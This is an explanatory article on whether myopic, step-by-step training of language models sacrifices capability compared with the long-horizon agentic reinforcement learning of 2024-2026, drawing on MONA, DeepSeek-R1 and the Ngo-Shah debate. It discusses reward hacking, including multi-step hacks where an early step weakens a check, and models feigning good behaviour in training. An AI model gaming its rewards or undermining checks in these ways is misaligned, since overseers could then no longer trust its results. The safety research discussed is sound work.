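# What the 2024 to 2026 shift to long-horizon agentic reinforcement learning shows about the cost of myopic training

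## Myopic training, long-horizon training and the quantity in question

Myopic training rewards each of an artificial intelligence system's actions only for itself or its immediate result, never for what it brings about later. Some AI safety researchers favour it because it gives a system less incentive to learn long plans that its overseers cannot follow. From 2024 to 2026, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly moved in the opposite direction, extending their training from single replies to long reasoning, coding agents and tasks that run for hours, often with a score only at the end. How much capability a myopic model would give up depends on how much of the newer models' improvement came from this longer training rather than from other changes in the same years, such as scale or training data.

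### Policies, rewards and discounting

In reinforcement learning, a learner called the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting state to the final reward.

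How much "led to" covers is up to the designer. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, defines the return that follows an action at step t as

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

and the agent's objective is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible. The symbol γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts now. At γ = 0.9 the tenth reward after an action counts for about 39% of its face value. At γ = 1 every later reward counts in full. At γ = 0 every term after the first vanishes and only R_{t+1} remains, and the textbook's own word for such an agent is "myopic". A designer can reach the same place by ending the episode after one action, since there is then no later reward to add, whatever γ is.

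Myopia loses no reward where actions affect only their own immediate reward. Elsewhere it can lose a lot, as the textbook's example of a can-collecting robot shows. When its battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. Recharging earns 0 and waiting earns a little on average, so a robot with γ = 0 never recharges. It either waits or risks a search that may strand it, at a penalty of 3. Suppose a wait earns 1 and a search earns 4 unless it strands the robot. Suppose also that a search on a full battery leaves it full nine times in ten, and that a search on a low one strands the robot half the time. With γ = 0 the robot always waits once its battery runs low, and from then on it averages 1 per step. With γ close to 1 the best policy is to search on a full battery and recharge on a low one, which averages about 3.6 per step, against about 3.4 for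 a robot that always searches.

In language model training the policy is the model itself, but what counts as one action is a matter of convention. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action and the full response as the episode, so even a short reply contains many actions, and the score for the reply is credited to all of them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on myopic training, instead ends a step when the model gets a reward or a response from its environment that it could take into account. Such a step is close to a turn, meaning one model output followed by one response from the user or the environment. Turns are the more useful unit for the question of myopia, but by this count a model that writes ten thousand words of reasoning and then gets one score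 for its answer has completed a one-turn episode. Training of this kind fits the safety case for myopia rather poorly because, as Farquhar and colleagues concede, a very long single step is also very hard to evaluate.

### One reply or a whole task

Classic chat training was myopic in the sense that the reward for a reply didn't depend on any later turn in the conversation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reinforcement learning was a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. In each episode, the model gets a prompt and writes one reply, the reward model returns one number,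 and the episode ends. On its own terms this worked very well, since contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many.

The training is myopic because the credit comes from a contractor's opinion of the reply, not from anything that happens afterwards. This is true even when the contractor prefers a reply because they expect it to still be useful next week.

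*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a software agent that starts with a bug report and a copy of the code. Each action is a command, such as opening a file, editing some lines or running a program, and the environment returns the output. This continues for dozens of turns until the agent submits its patch. A test suite then runs, and the attempt's reward is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails, minus a deduction if the attempt took too many turns. The team sampled ten attempts per problem, subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided by the standard deviation. If three of the ten pass (ignoring the deduction), each passing attempt gets roughly +1.5 and each failing one roughly −0.65. The algorithm applies that single number to every token of the attempt,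 so the command that opened the first file gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug.

In symbols, following Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, one-reply training maximises

J = E[r(a)],

the expected score of a single response a, while agentic training maximises

J = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)], summed over t = 0, …, T − 1, with T greater than 1.

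They write γ as strictly less than 1, but Yang and colleagues found that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1 and that developers rarely try anything else. So how myopic a language model's training is depends mainly on the length of the episode.

This also means that lowering γ is not enough to make whole-task training myopic. With one outcome reward at the end and γ = 1, every action's return equals the final score. If γ is set to 0 with the same reward, every action except the last has a return of zero, so the earlier steps get no training signal. Myopic training therefore needs a separate score for each step, and the source of that score matters a great deal.

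*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes in its review of current methods that credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps earned the final reward, gets harder as episodes lengthen. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that researchers consistently respond to this problem by adding process rewards, which are denser scores for individual steps. Process rewards do not in themselves shorten the training horizon. If the algorithm adds up later step scores and credits the sum to an earlier action, the training is still long-horizon.

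According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), the methods that shape a model's helpfulness and manners still rely heavily on judgments of individual responses. The same model can easily have gone through both this one-reply training and long-horizon training, which makes it hard to tell what effect either had from the finished model.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use "horizon" for several quantities that can move independently.

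The first is the length of the task. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or interactions it takes to get from the starting state to completion, and they stress that this is a property of the task and not of whatever system attempts it. Then there is the training horizon: how many later steps can add to the reward credited to an action during training. The third might be called the goal horizon, meaning how far ahead the trained model's own aims reach. (The "time horizon" reported by the evaluation group METR is something else again, a measure of capability in human working time.)

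The length of a model's tasks can easily differ from its training horizon. A developer can take a model trained only on single replies, put it in a loop with tools and a place to keep notes, and have it work for hours. The definitions don't rule out its doing the job well, but whether it does is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues make the related point that models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs.

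The gap between training horizon and goal horizon matters more for safety. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and argues that the first may produce the second but does not guarantee it. Its test case is a button that gives a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Training that assigns credit separately for each episode reinforces pressing the button. An agent that does not press it is giving weight to something outside the episode its reward covered.

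*Non-myopia stories* collects six possible reasons why a model trained on short episodes might pursue distant results. One is simplicity, because "collect stamps" is a shorter goal than "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today" and training may favour the shorter one. Another is that the judge may reward predicted long-term effects. If a person scores each new feature in a codebase by guessing how many users it will attract, a model can score well by forecasting user growth itself and picking features to match. It then works towards a distant result, although its reward never depended on the actual result. A third is selection from outside the episode, for instance when developers repeatedly copy the model versions that did best over many episodes. Most of this is argument rather than measurement, but the essay cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which selection of this third kind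 sometimes produced non-myopic behaviour.

The converse inference, from long episodes to unlimited ambitions, is also shaky. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might feign good behaviour in training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines episodes a month long. Training can then penalise a model for ignoring effects within the month, but not for neglecting the year five trillion, because no update depends on what happens then. Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, since they build habits of reasoning about the far future, but he calls part of the intuition hazy and hard to justify. That seems about right. A short training horizon removes one source of pressure towards long-range goals, but it gives no assurance that such goals are absent.

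### The safety motive

The pressure comes from reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues focus on multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are each necessary for the reward. For example, an early step might weaken a check that a later step has to pass. Each step can look harmless on inspection, and the overall strategy may be one that no human has seen before.

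They illustrate the difficulty with Move 37 from AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, but it was brilliant. Rewarding a move that experts don't understand is fine in Go, because the rules define winning perfectly. When the reward only approximates what people want, a strategy they can't understand may be a discovery or an exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens both, and the overseer may have no way to tell which one it is.

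Under myopic training, later rewards don't count towards earlier actions, so training gives the agent no incentive to prepare a hack several steps ahead, even one that nobody could detect. The overseer only has to judge one step at a time. A single flattering reply can still win undeserved approval, though, and the model may have picked up aims of its own elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that myopic training stops an agent from learning incomprehensible good strategies as well as bad ones.

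### A bug fix under three kinds of reward

A hypothetical example shows how myopic training can lead to worse final performance. A coding agent gets a bug report and has two possible first moves. It can patch the code at once, which looks like progress and earns an immediate score of 0.6, but the finished work then passes the final tests only 50% of the time. Or it can first write a small test that reproduces the bug. This fixes nothing and earns an immediate score of 0, but it shows the agent what is wrong and raises the final success rate to 80%.

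| What the first move earns | Patch at once | Write a test first | What the agent learns | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate score | 0.6 | 0 | Patch at once | 50% |
| Outcome reward, credited to every step | 0.5 on average | 0.8 on average | Write a test first | 80% |
| Accurate far-sighted approval | 0.5 | 0.8 | Write a test first | 80% |

Under the immediate score the agent learns the worse habit, and more training only makes the habit firmer.

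Under outcome reward, the policy learns the better opening, but the signal is noisy. Suppose it makes ten attempts with each opening, and five of the patch-first attempts and eight of the test-first attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.65. Test-first attempts average 0.15 above that and patch-first attempts 0.15 below, so the policy shifts toward testing first. But the five successful patch-first attempts still get positive credit, and the two failed test-first attempts get negative credit. This noise averages out quickly when there are only two openings to compare, but it takes many more attempts when there are dozens of turns, each with its own choice.

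Far-sighted approval is an overseer's rating of a step that takes the step's expected later effects into account. The MONA method trains on ratings of this kind. If the overseer knows that a reproducing test usually helps later, it rates the test 0.8 immediately. The agent then learns the same habit as under outcome reward, although the training is fully myopic and the final result never affects the first step's reward. The ratings must be accurate, since an overseer who thinks such tests are a waste of time and rates them 0.4 puts the agent back at 50%.

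One of the main cruxes is how often overseers can be that accurate. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. Someone who could not devise a legal and ethical plan to make a billion dollars within a year might still be able to tell good next steps from bad ones. An AI that cared only about approval of its next suggestion could then guide them to that goal. Carlsmith also grants that some tasks may be too hard to check step by step, and that the approach may not be competitive with training directly on long-run results.

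### The cost of myopia

Ouyang and colleagues used the phrase "alignment tax" for the performance their method lost on some standard language tests. The cost of myopia is a tax of that family, with a narrower definition: the capability lost when only the training horizon is shortened and all else is held equal. Written as a difference,

cost of myopia = S(long) − S(myopic),

where S is the success rate on the same unseen tasks, and the two models differ only in how many later steps could add to the reward for an action. It is a counterfactual quantity. At least one of the two models usually does not exist, because a developer trains a product one way and does not train its twin the other way for comparison.

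Even in the toy bug-fix case, the difference has no single value. It is 30 percentage points between outcome reward and the immediate score, and zero between outcome reward and accurate approval. If the developer keeps the outcome reward but stops crediting it to the first move, the agent keeps whatever habit it started with. An agent that started out writing a test first in one attempt out of five would then succeed 56% of the time, which is 24 points lower than if the first move were also credited. That is still better than training on the immediate score, which made the agent worse than it was at the start.

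In another variant, both agents receive the immediate score and the final result, and only γ differs. Patching at once is worth 0.6 against 0 for the alternative at γ = 0, and 1.1 against 0.8 at γ = 1. Both agents therefore patch at once and succeed half the time. The measured cost of myopia is zero, but only because the bad immediate score misleads the long-horizon agent too. Any estimate of that cost therefore depends on the reward scheme, and a low estimate may reflect either good step-by-step feedback or a poorly designed long-horizon agent in the comparison.

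An ideal measurement would train both models on the same tasks and from the same base model, meaning the model before the reinforcement learning under study. A base model that already writes a reproducing test nine times out of ten has little left to learn from distant rewards. Golubev and colleagues raised their model's success on a standard set of software problems from 11% to 39%, but a preliminary round of ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts had already brought it to about 20%. The study also had no myopic arm. The last stage of reinforcement learning, which raised the score from about 36% to 39%, doubled both the maximum number of turns and the length of text the model could work with, removed the easier problems and changed the batch size. We can't tell from those figures how much the extra turns contributed, because all these changes happened together.

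The comparison should also match training compute carefully. A whole-task attempt may use dozens of turns to produce one score, while a myopic method can get a score from each turn, so two runs with the same number of attempts may differ widely in computation and feedback. The trained models should also have the same number of turns and the same computation in the final test. Otherwise, the comparison will include the effect of test-time compute.

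Reward information is probably the hardest of these to equalise. An outcome reward carries facts about the world, such as whether the tests passed. The strict form of far-sighted approval that Farquhar and colleagues require may not use the observed consequences of the agent's action, so the myopic model doesn't get those facts. But an expert overseer can give it knowledge that the long-horizon model never received. The cleanest design gives both models identical scores at every step and varies only whether later scores count towards earlier actions. This isolates the horizon, but it sometimes gives one of the models a reward scheme that no sensible developer would have chosen for it.

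## What theory predicts about short and long training horizons

Myopic training costs no capability at all if the score for each step already reflects everything the step will lead to. Reinforcement learning theorists call that ideal score the optimal value of the action. Q*(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then plays perfectly until the end of the episode. It satisfies

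Q*(s, a) = E[r + max Q*(s′, a′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q*, without looking any further ahead, earns as much as any agent can, because the score already contains the whole future. The accurate ratings of 0.5 and 0.8 in the bug-fix example were scores of this kind.

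Nobody can supply exact values of Q* for real work, so what matters is how fast performance falls as the scores get worse.

### How scoring errors add up

Suppose an episode has H steps, every score is within e of the true Q*, and the agent always picks the action with the highest score. At some step the best action is a*, but the agent picks b because b scores at least as well. At worst the overseer has overrated b by e and underrated a* by e, so

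Q*(b) ≥ score(b) − e ≥ score(a*) − e ≥ Q*(a*) − 2e.

One wrong choice therefore gives up at most 2e, counting everything that perfect play could still have earned afterwards. The agent then faces the same problem with one step fewer to go, and may lose another 2e there. Over the whole episode,

loss ≤ 2e + 2e + … + 2e = 2eH.

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, by Singh and Yee, proves the version for endless tasks with a discount factor γ. The bound is 2e/(1 − γ), with 1/(1 − γ) replacing H.

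In a task of 200 steps with a maximum return of 1, the agent loses at most 0.4 if e is 0.001. If e is 0.01, the formula gives a maximum loss of 4, which is more than the maximum return, so it guarantees nothing. It stops being informative once e reaches 0.0025. When the return is the chance of success, an overseer must therefore judge that chance to within a quarter of a percentage point at every step for the guarantee to hold any information.

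The requirement is stricter still for an overseer who scores each step by looking one step ahead and trusting their own score for what comes next. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) restates the standard result that one-step errors of e in such scores can build up over H steps to errors of eH in the values and a loss of 2eH². Keeping the loss under 0.4 over 200 steps would then require one-step errors of at most five millionths.

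These are worst cases, though an unlucky agent can reach the 2eH limit. If every step offers a choice between a reward of 2e and a reward of zero, and the scores make the two look equal, the agent may choose zero at all 200 steps. Most errors do less harm. If an overseer overrates every action by the same amount, the agent loses nothing, because the ranking stays the same. The agent can only go wrong at a close call, where some inferior action is within 2e of the best one. If an episode never contains more than ten close calls, an error of 0.01 reduces total reward by at most 0.2, however many other steps there are. So a long task isn't necessarily hard to supervise step by step. But overseers probably make their largest errors on unfamiliar strategies, where a capable agent also has the most to gain.

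### Ngo and Shah on approval and reward

In 2020 two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, debated online whether training on approval has any advantage over ordinary reward. Ngo argued that the two kinds of feedback can be converted into each other. Anyone who knows the right reward can, in principle, work out Q* and use it as approval. In the other direction, take any approval function M(s, a) and define

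R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′).

The reward R for a step is now the approval M it earned minus the discounted approval for the best next step. An agent that maximises R over whole episodes has M as its optimal value function, so it prefers the same actions as a myopic agent that maximises M. In the bug-fix example, if the overseer rates a reproducing test 0.4 and the best next move 0.8, the agent's reward for writing the test is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, ignoring discounting.

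Ngo's main objection to myopic training was the work it leaves to the supervisor, who has to judge each action when the agent takes it. AlphaGo's designers only had to write a program that recognises a won game. Ngo thought the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merit of every move. Similarly, when an agent sends an email, ordinary training lets the supervisor give it 0 for now and reward the agent later if a reply shows that the email worked, but myopic training requires the supervisor to score the email immediately.

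Shah agreed that this is a significant handicap wherever people can specify the reward correctly, and that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. But no one can wait a hundred years to grade an action, so somebody has to predict its long-term effects, and he didn't want to leave that prediction to an agent whose idea of "good" might be wrong. He also noted that approval comes with the credit assignment already done, so converting it into reward makes the agent redo that work.

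The equivalence concerns only which policy is best once learning has finished. Any disadvantage or advantage of myopic training would come from how hard the feedback is to produce or to learn from, which the equivalence does not address.

Shah's central safety claim was that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. His example was a boat-racing agent that went round in circles to collect points, behaviour that no human watching would have approved. The mathematics only partly supports his claim. If a reward function is wrong by at most d at every step, the agent that maximises it loses at most 2dH, which has the same form as the limit for approval. The two approaches differ when an error is large but confined to a few states, because a long-horizon agent has a reason to steer towards those states, whereas a myopic agent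 gains from the error only if it happens to be there.

Ngo accepted something close to this for agents that tamper with their own feedback, but he replied that an approval function good enough to train a competitive agent would bring the problem back. He imagined a model that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest, and any propaganda in the predicted text may sway them. If they can't predict the text in enough detail to be swayed, they probably can't judge the plan well enough either.

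By the end, Shah thought the disagreement was about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. He hoped they could if the overseer is more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. He granted that an overseer less intelligent than the agent would probably have to look at consequences. On capability, Ngo therefore has the stronger case for tasks like Go, where the result is easy to check but hardly anyone can recognise the best move.

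Ngo also considered a compromise he called semi-myopia, in which the supervisor waits until the end of the episode and then rates every step. This recovers much of the lost information. But later results can then affect the ratings of earlier steps, so the training isn't strictly myopic, and it rewards an agent for using its early steps to impress the supervisor later. Ngo said he would think better of myopia if long-term credit assignment turned out to be a major bottleneck for reinforcement learning.

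### What long horizons cost

Subtracting the group's average score, called a baseline, removes some of the noise in outcome reward. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *From Outcomes to Actions* why this works less well over many turns. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, but after one particularly good search the chance rises to 90%. The right baseline from then on is 0.9, which gives the learning signal an average squared size of 0.09. The group average of 0.5 gives 0.25, nearly three times as much. In their search experiments, this mismatch could get worse as they allowed more turns. Adding a second network that estimates the chance of success at every turn makes training steadier but slower, because that network needs training too.

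Jiang, Li and colleagues also warn that the noise can grow exponentially with the horizon. That seems too strong for a pass-or-fail score, whose variance never exceeds 0.25. But more actions still mean more noise, because each update sums one noisy term per action.

Exploration is a separate difficulty, because an agent can't learn from a success it never has. In the worst case, only one sequence of actions earns a reward. With A actions available at each of T steps, there are A^T sequences, and *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that some environments force any algorithm to try about half of them. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the worst case is about 10^25 steps of play, but two standard algorithms solved it in under 1.5 million.

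Language models don't start from random play either. If a task needs 20 correct decisions in a row and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 12% of attempts, which gives outcome reward some successes to reinforce. At 50% per decision, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Much of the apparent difficulty of a long horizon therefore depends on how good the base model already is.

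In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information models get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, he estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits of new information for most of the run. A pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit per episode, a maximum it reaches only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 99% success rate, it supplies about 0.08 bits. Reasoning models of late 2024 and early 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per episode, and Ord guesses that a task at the frontier for agents takes about a million. He estimates that reinforcement learning therefore supplies between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

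Ord calls these ceilings. A model may not absorb everything that pretraining offers, partial credit can raise the information in a score, and a bit about whether the task succeeded is more useful than a bit about the wording of a comment. He thinks reinforcement learning succeeds anyway because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, and he expects it to bring less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came with larger pretraining runs. Ord later made stronger claims about how reinforcement learning scales. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the scaling data are limited and that developers have probably made this training considerably more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

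Ord's argument is about how rarely the model is scored, not how far back credit for a score reaches. The same problem arises within a single long turn of reasoning. If an overseer graded each of 100 turns pass or fail, the episode could supply up to 100 bits of information, and a long-horizon learner could use those grades as easily as a myopic one.

Developers of training methods have tried to make better use of the one score. *Self-Credit*, a paper from Meta (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), has a search agent do part of the credit assignment itself. When its working text gets too long, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that held the crucial evidence. The algorithm then compares the citations across several attempts at the same question. A turn gets extra credit if at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed attempt does. It gets a heavier penalty if at least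 two failed attempts cite it and no successful attempt does. If both kinds of attempt cite it, the turn gets no adjustment.

This method beat the strongest rival training method on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step search, by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set had only 83 questions, so the margins amount to roughly seven and five questions. The method also assumes that turns contribute independently to the result, which is doubtful in tasks where early steps set up later ones. Even so, the gains suggest that training with plain outcome reward leaves much of the useful information in an episode unused. An experiment that compares myopic training only with plain outcome reward may therefore understate the benefit of a long horizon.

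### Forecasts based on horizon length

Before long-horizon agentic training existed, a common view was that the compute it required would grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. The best-known version is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra used an "effective horizon length", roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse, and multiplied it by the number of samples a model of a given size needs. All else equal, a horizon of an hour would require 3,600 times as much compute as a horizon of a second. Cotra was very uncertain about the right length and spread the forecast over short, medium and long cases.

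Some theory supports the idea that the experience needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) studied problems with a limited number of states and a total reward of at most 1 per episode. Earlier researchers had conjectured that the number of episodes needed must grow at least in proportion to H, the number of steps in each episode. Wang and colleagues proved that it need only grow with the logarithm of H. Because each episode contains H steps, the total experience needed grows only slightly faster than the horizon. However, their algorithm is far from anything developers use, and its bound on the number of episodes grows with the fifth power of the number of states.

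A commenter in an online forum disputed what people inferred from such forecasts. They argued that models trained only on short-range prediction still learn a great deal about how the world works over longer periods, so developers could quickly tune a capable one to pursue long-range goals. They saw most planning as short-range thinking applied to a long-range question. They did expect these models to be at a disadvantage on complex skills that can only be judged over long periods, and left open whether coming to understand a field deeply is one of them.

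The forecast's long-horizon cases poorly predicted how developers would build agents. Ord puts GPT-4's training data at about 10^13 tokens. The same number of 10,000-token episodes would come to 10^17 tokens, but developers produced long-reasoning models with far less training than that. They began with a model that had already learned most of what it needed from next-token prediction. The forecast still supports the weaker claim that an episode twice as long takes at least twice as much compute to run.

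The reply has held up better. Yin and colleagues raised their smaller model's score on BrowseComp-Plus by 37 points using only 747 training questions, with repeated attempts at each. Part of that gain probably came from the summaries, since the untrained model worked without them. "Quickly" also fits the leading developers less well, because by Ord's account they now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

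### When less lookahead works better

A longer horizon is not always better even when the true goal is distant. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, looked at agents that estimate how their environment works from limited data and then plan with that estimate. They evaluated every plan at a discount factor of 0.99 but let the planner use a lower one. Their limit on the planner's loss has two parts:

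loss ≤ (cost of ignoring distant rewards) + (cost of trusting a faulty model).

The first part falls to zero as the planner's γ approaches 0.99. The second shrinks as data accumulate but rises with γ, because a higher γ allows more overfitting. At γ = 0, the only candidate policy is the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state (barring ties). As γ rises, more policies become candidates, and some will look good only because of quirks in the data.

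They tested this on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, using between 5 and 50 short samples of experience. The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. A planner that searched ahead in a larger game also did best at an intermediate depth, and that depth increased as it simulated more games. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the idea with evidence that the benefit of a lower γ also depends on how evenly the data cover the environment. The best horizon was short but not zero, so none of this favours full myopia. These are also small planning problems, very different from language models.

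*POMRL* (2022) adds that a planner's best horizon lengthens with more accurate prior knowledge, much as it does with more data. If that carries over to language models, longer training horizons should have become more worthwhile as base models improved, which would fit the timing of the shift.

To study when reinforcement learning with neural networks works, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 games and puzzles with no randomness and computed the true value of every action in each. In 104 of them, an agent could play perfectly by choosing the action that would turn out best if all its later moves were random. PPO, a standard training algorithm, found the best policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. In those 15, looking a few steps ahead before assuming random moves was enough to play perfectly.

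Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure called the effective horizon, which is unrelated to Cotra's. It combines the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively with the number of random continuations it needs to judge the results. Its predictions of how much training PPO would need had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual amounts, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

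The random continuations run to the end of the episode, so the effective horizon can be short even when every reward arrives at the end and a learner that ignores distant rewards gets nothing. The result suggests that long-horizon training works mainly where good early moves pay off even when clumsy play follows. An overseer may also find those moves relatively easy to recognise, since they don't depend on foreseeing a brilliant follow-up. Myopic training with far-sighted approval could therefore lose the least performance in the tasks where long-horizon training does best. The study leaves out chance and the ability to generalise from one state to another, both of which matter a great deal for language models.

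### Predictions to test

If scoring errors are the main reason myopic training does worse than whole-task training, the gap between them should widen with the number of steps where the best choice is hard to judge, and narrow as overseers improve. If a wide gap remained even with accurate step scores, it would need another explanation, such as a failure to learn from the scores.

If infrequent scoring is what limits training, scoring individual steps should help even when the training horizon stays the same, and models trained on outcome reward alone should learn less per token as episodes get longer. Ord's account also implies that models will only gain skills close to the tasks developers train them on, so broad improvement in untrained areas would be evidence against it.

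The planning results imply that a moderate horizon should work best when training data are scarce or the base model is weak, and that stronger base models should gain more from longer horizons. But strong base models also have less left to learn, and only comparisons across base models can show which effect is larger. The exploration argument implies that gains should be concentrated in tasks where the base model sometimes succeeds, and small where an early step helps only if a rare sequence of later steps follows.

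Testing the forecasts requires counting episodes as well as tokens. If the same base model needs about the same number of episodes for a given gain on longer tasks, the number of training tokens grows roughly in proportion to task length. If a model tuned only on short tasks does nearly as well on long tasks as one trained on them, the forum reply's claim holds for more than goals, and myopic training sacrifices little performance on those tasks.

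## What developers chose to train, and what their choices reveal

From 2024 to 2026, the leading developers lengthened training episodes by letting models reason for longer within a single turn and by setting them tasks that take many turns. If a turn counts as one step, only the extra turns depart from myopic training. The evidence each system provides about the cost of myopia therefore depends on how its episodes were lengthened.

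### Longer reasoning in one turn

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought, working through the problem in ordinary language, before it replies. Through reinforcement learning, it learned to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the chat model GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking.

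OpenAI didn't disclose o1's reward, its episode length or how the algorithm spread credit over the chain of thought, so outsiders had to guess. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observers thought that OpenAI had used human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning, in line with process-focused training the company had described in 2023. *o1 a technical primer*, an online reconstruction, concludes that the model learned to search for answers within its chain of thought, without a separate search algorithm. If OpenAI did score individual steps, o1 is much weaker evidence for the value of distant rewards.

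### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and explained how it had made it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples and used reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long. An automatic check rewarded correct final answers, and a second reward of equal weight went to answers in the required format, but neither reward scored the reasoning itself.

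DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by scoring each answer against the average of its group of 16 and crediting every token equally. Golubev and colleagues later assigned credit in much the same way for their software agent. Over 10,400 updates, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

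After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The higher limit also let the model spend more computation on each answer, so we can't tell whether the longer episodes or the extra computation improved accuracy. Each answer is a single turn, so a developer who insisted on myopic training between turns could have trained R1-Zero exactly as DeepSeek did.

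A side experiment by DeepSeek bears more directly on how far credit should reach within an answer. It compared DeepSeek's algorithm with PPO on mathematics problems, using a smaller model. PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial answer, and a setting called λ controls how heavily PPO relies on those predictions. At λ = 1, each token's credit includes the final score at full strength. At the common default of 0.95, the score's direct influence shrinks by 5% with each token of distance from the end, so a token 100 places back gets less than 1% of it and its credit depends mostly on the predictions. With λ at 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than DeepSeek's algorithm, but it did nearly as well with λ at 1.

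Guo and colleagues think such predictions are unreliable because a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer reveals little about the final one. An overseer who had to rate half-finished reasoning would face the same difficulty. DeepSeek also tried process rewards and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right. Human labelling was too slow to scale, and they concluded that a learned scorer of steps inevitably leads to reward hacking. However, they published no scores from these trials, and they caution that their failures don't show that the approach can't work.

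DeepSeek trained its public model, DeepSeek-R1, in several more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a much larger set, and ran a last round of reinforcement learning. That last round added scores from reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, the same kind of one-reply feedback that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. DeepSeek used these scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 updates because longer use led to reward hacking, in which the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The round raised the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%, but it raised the score on ArenaHard, a test of general requests, from 75.6 to 92.3.

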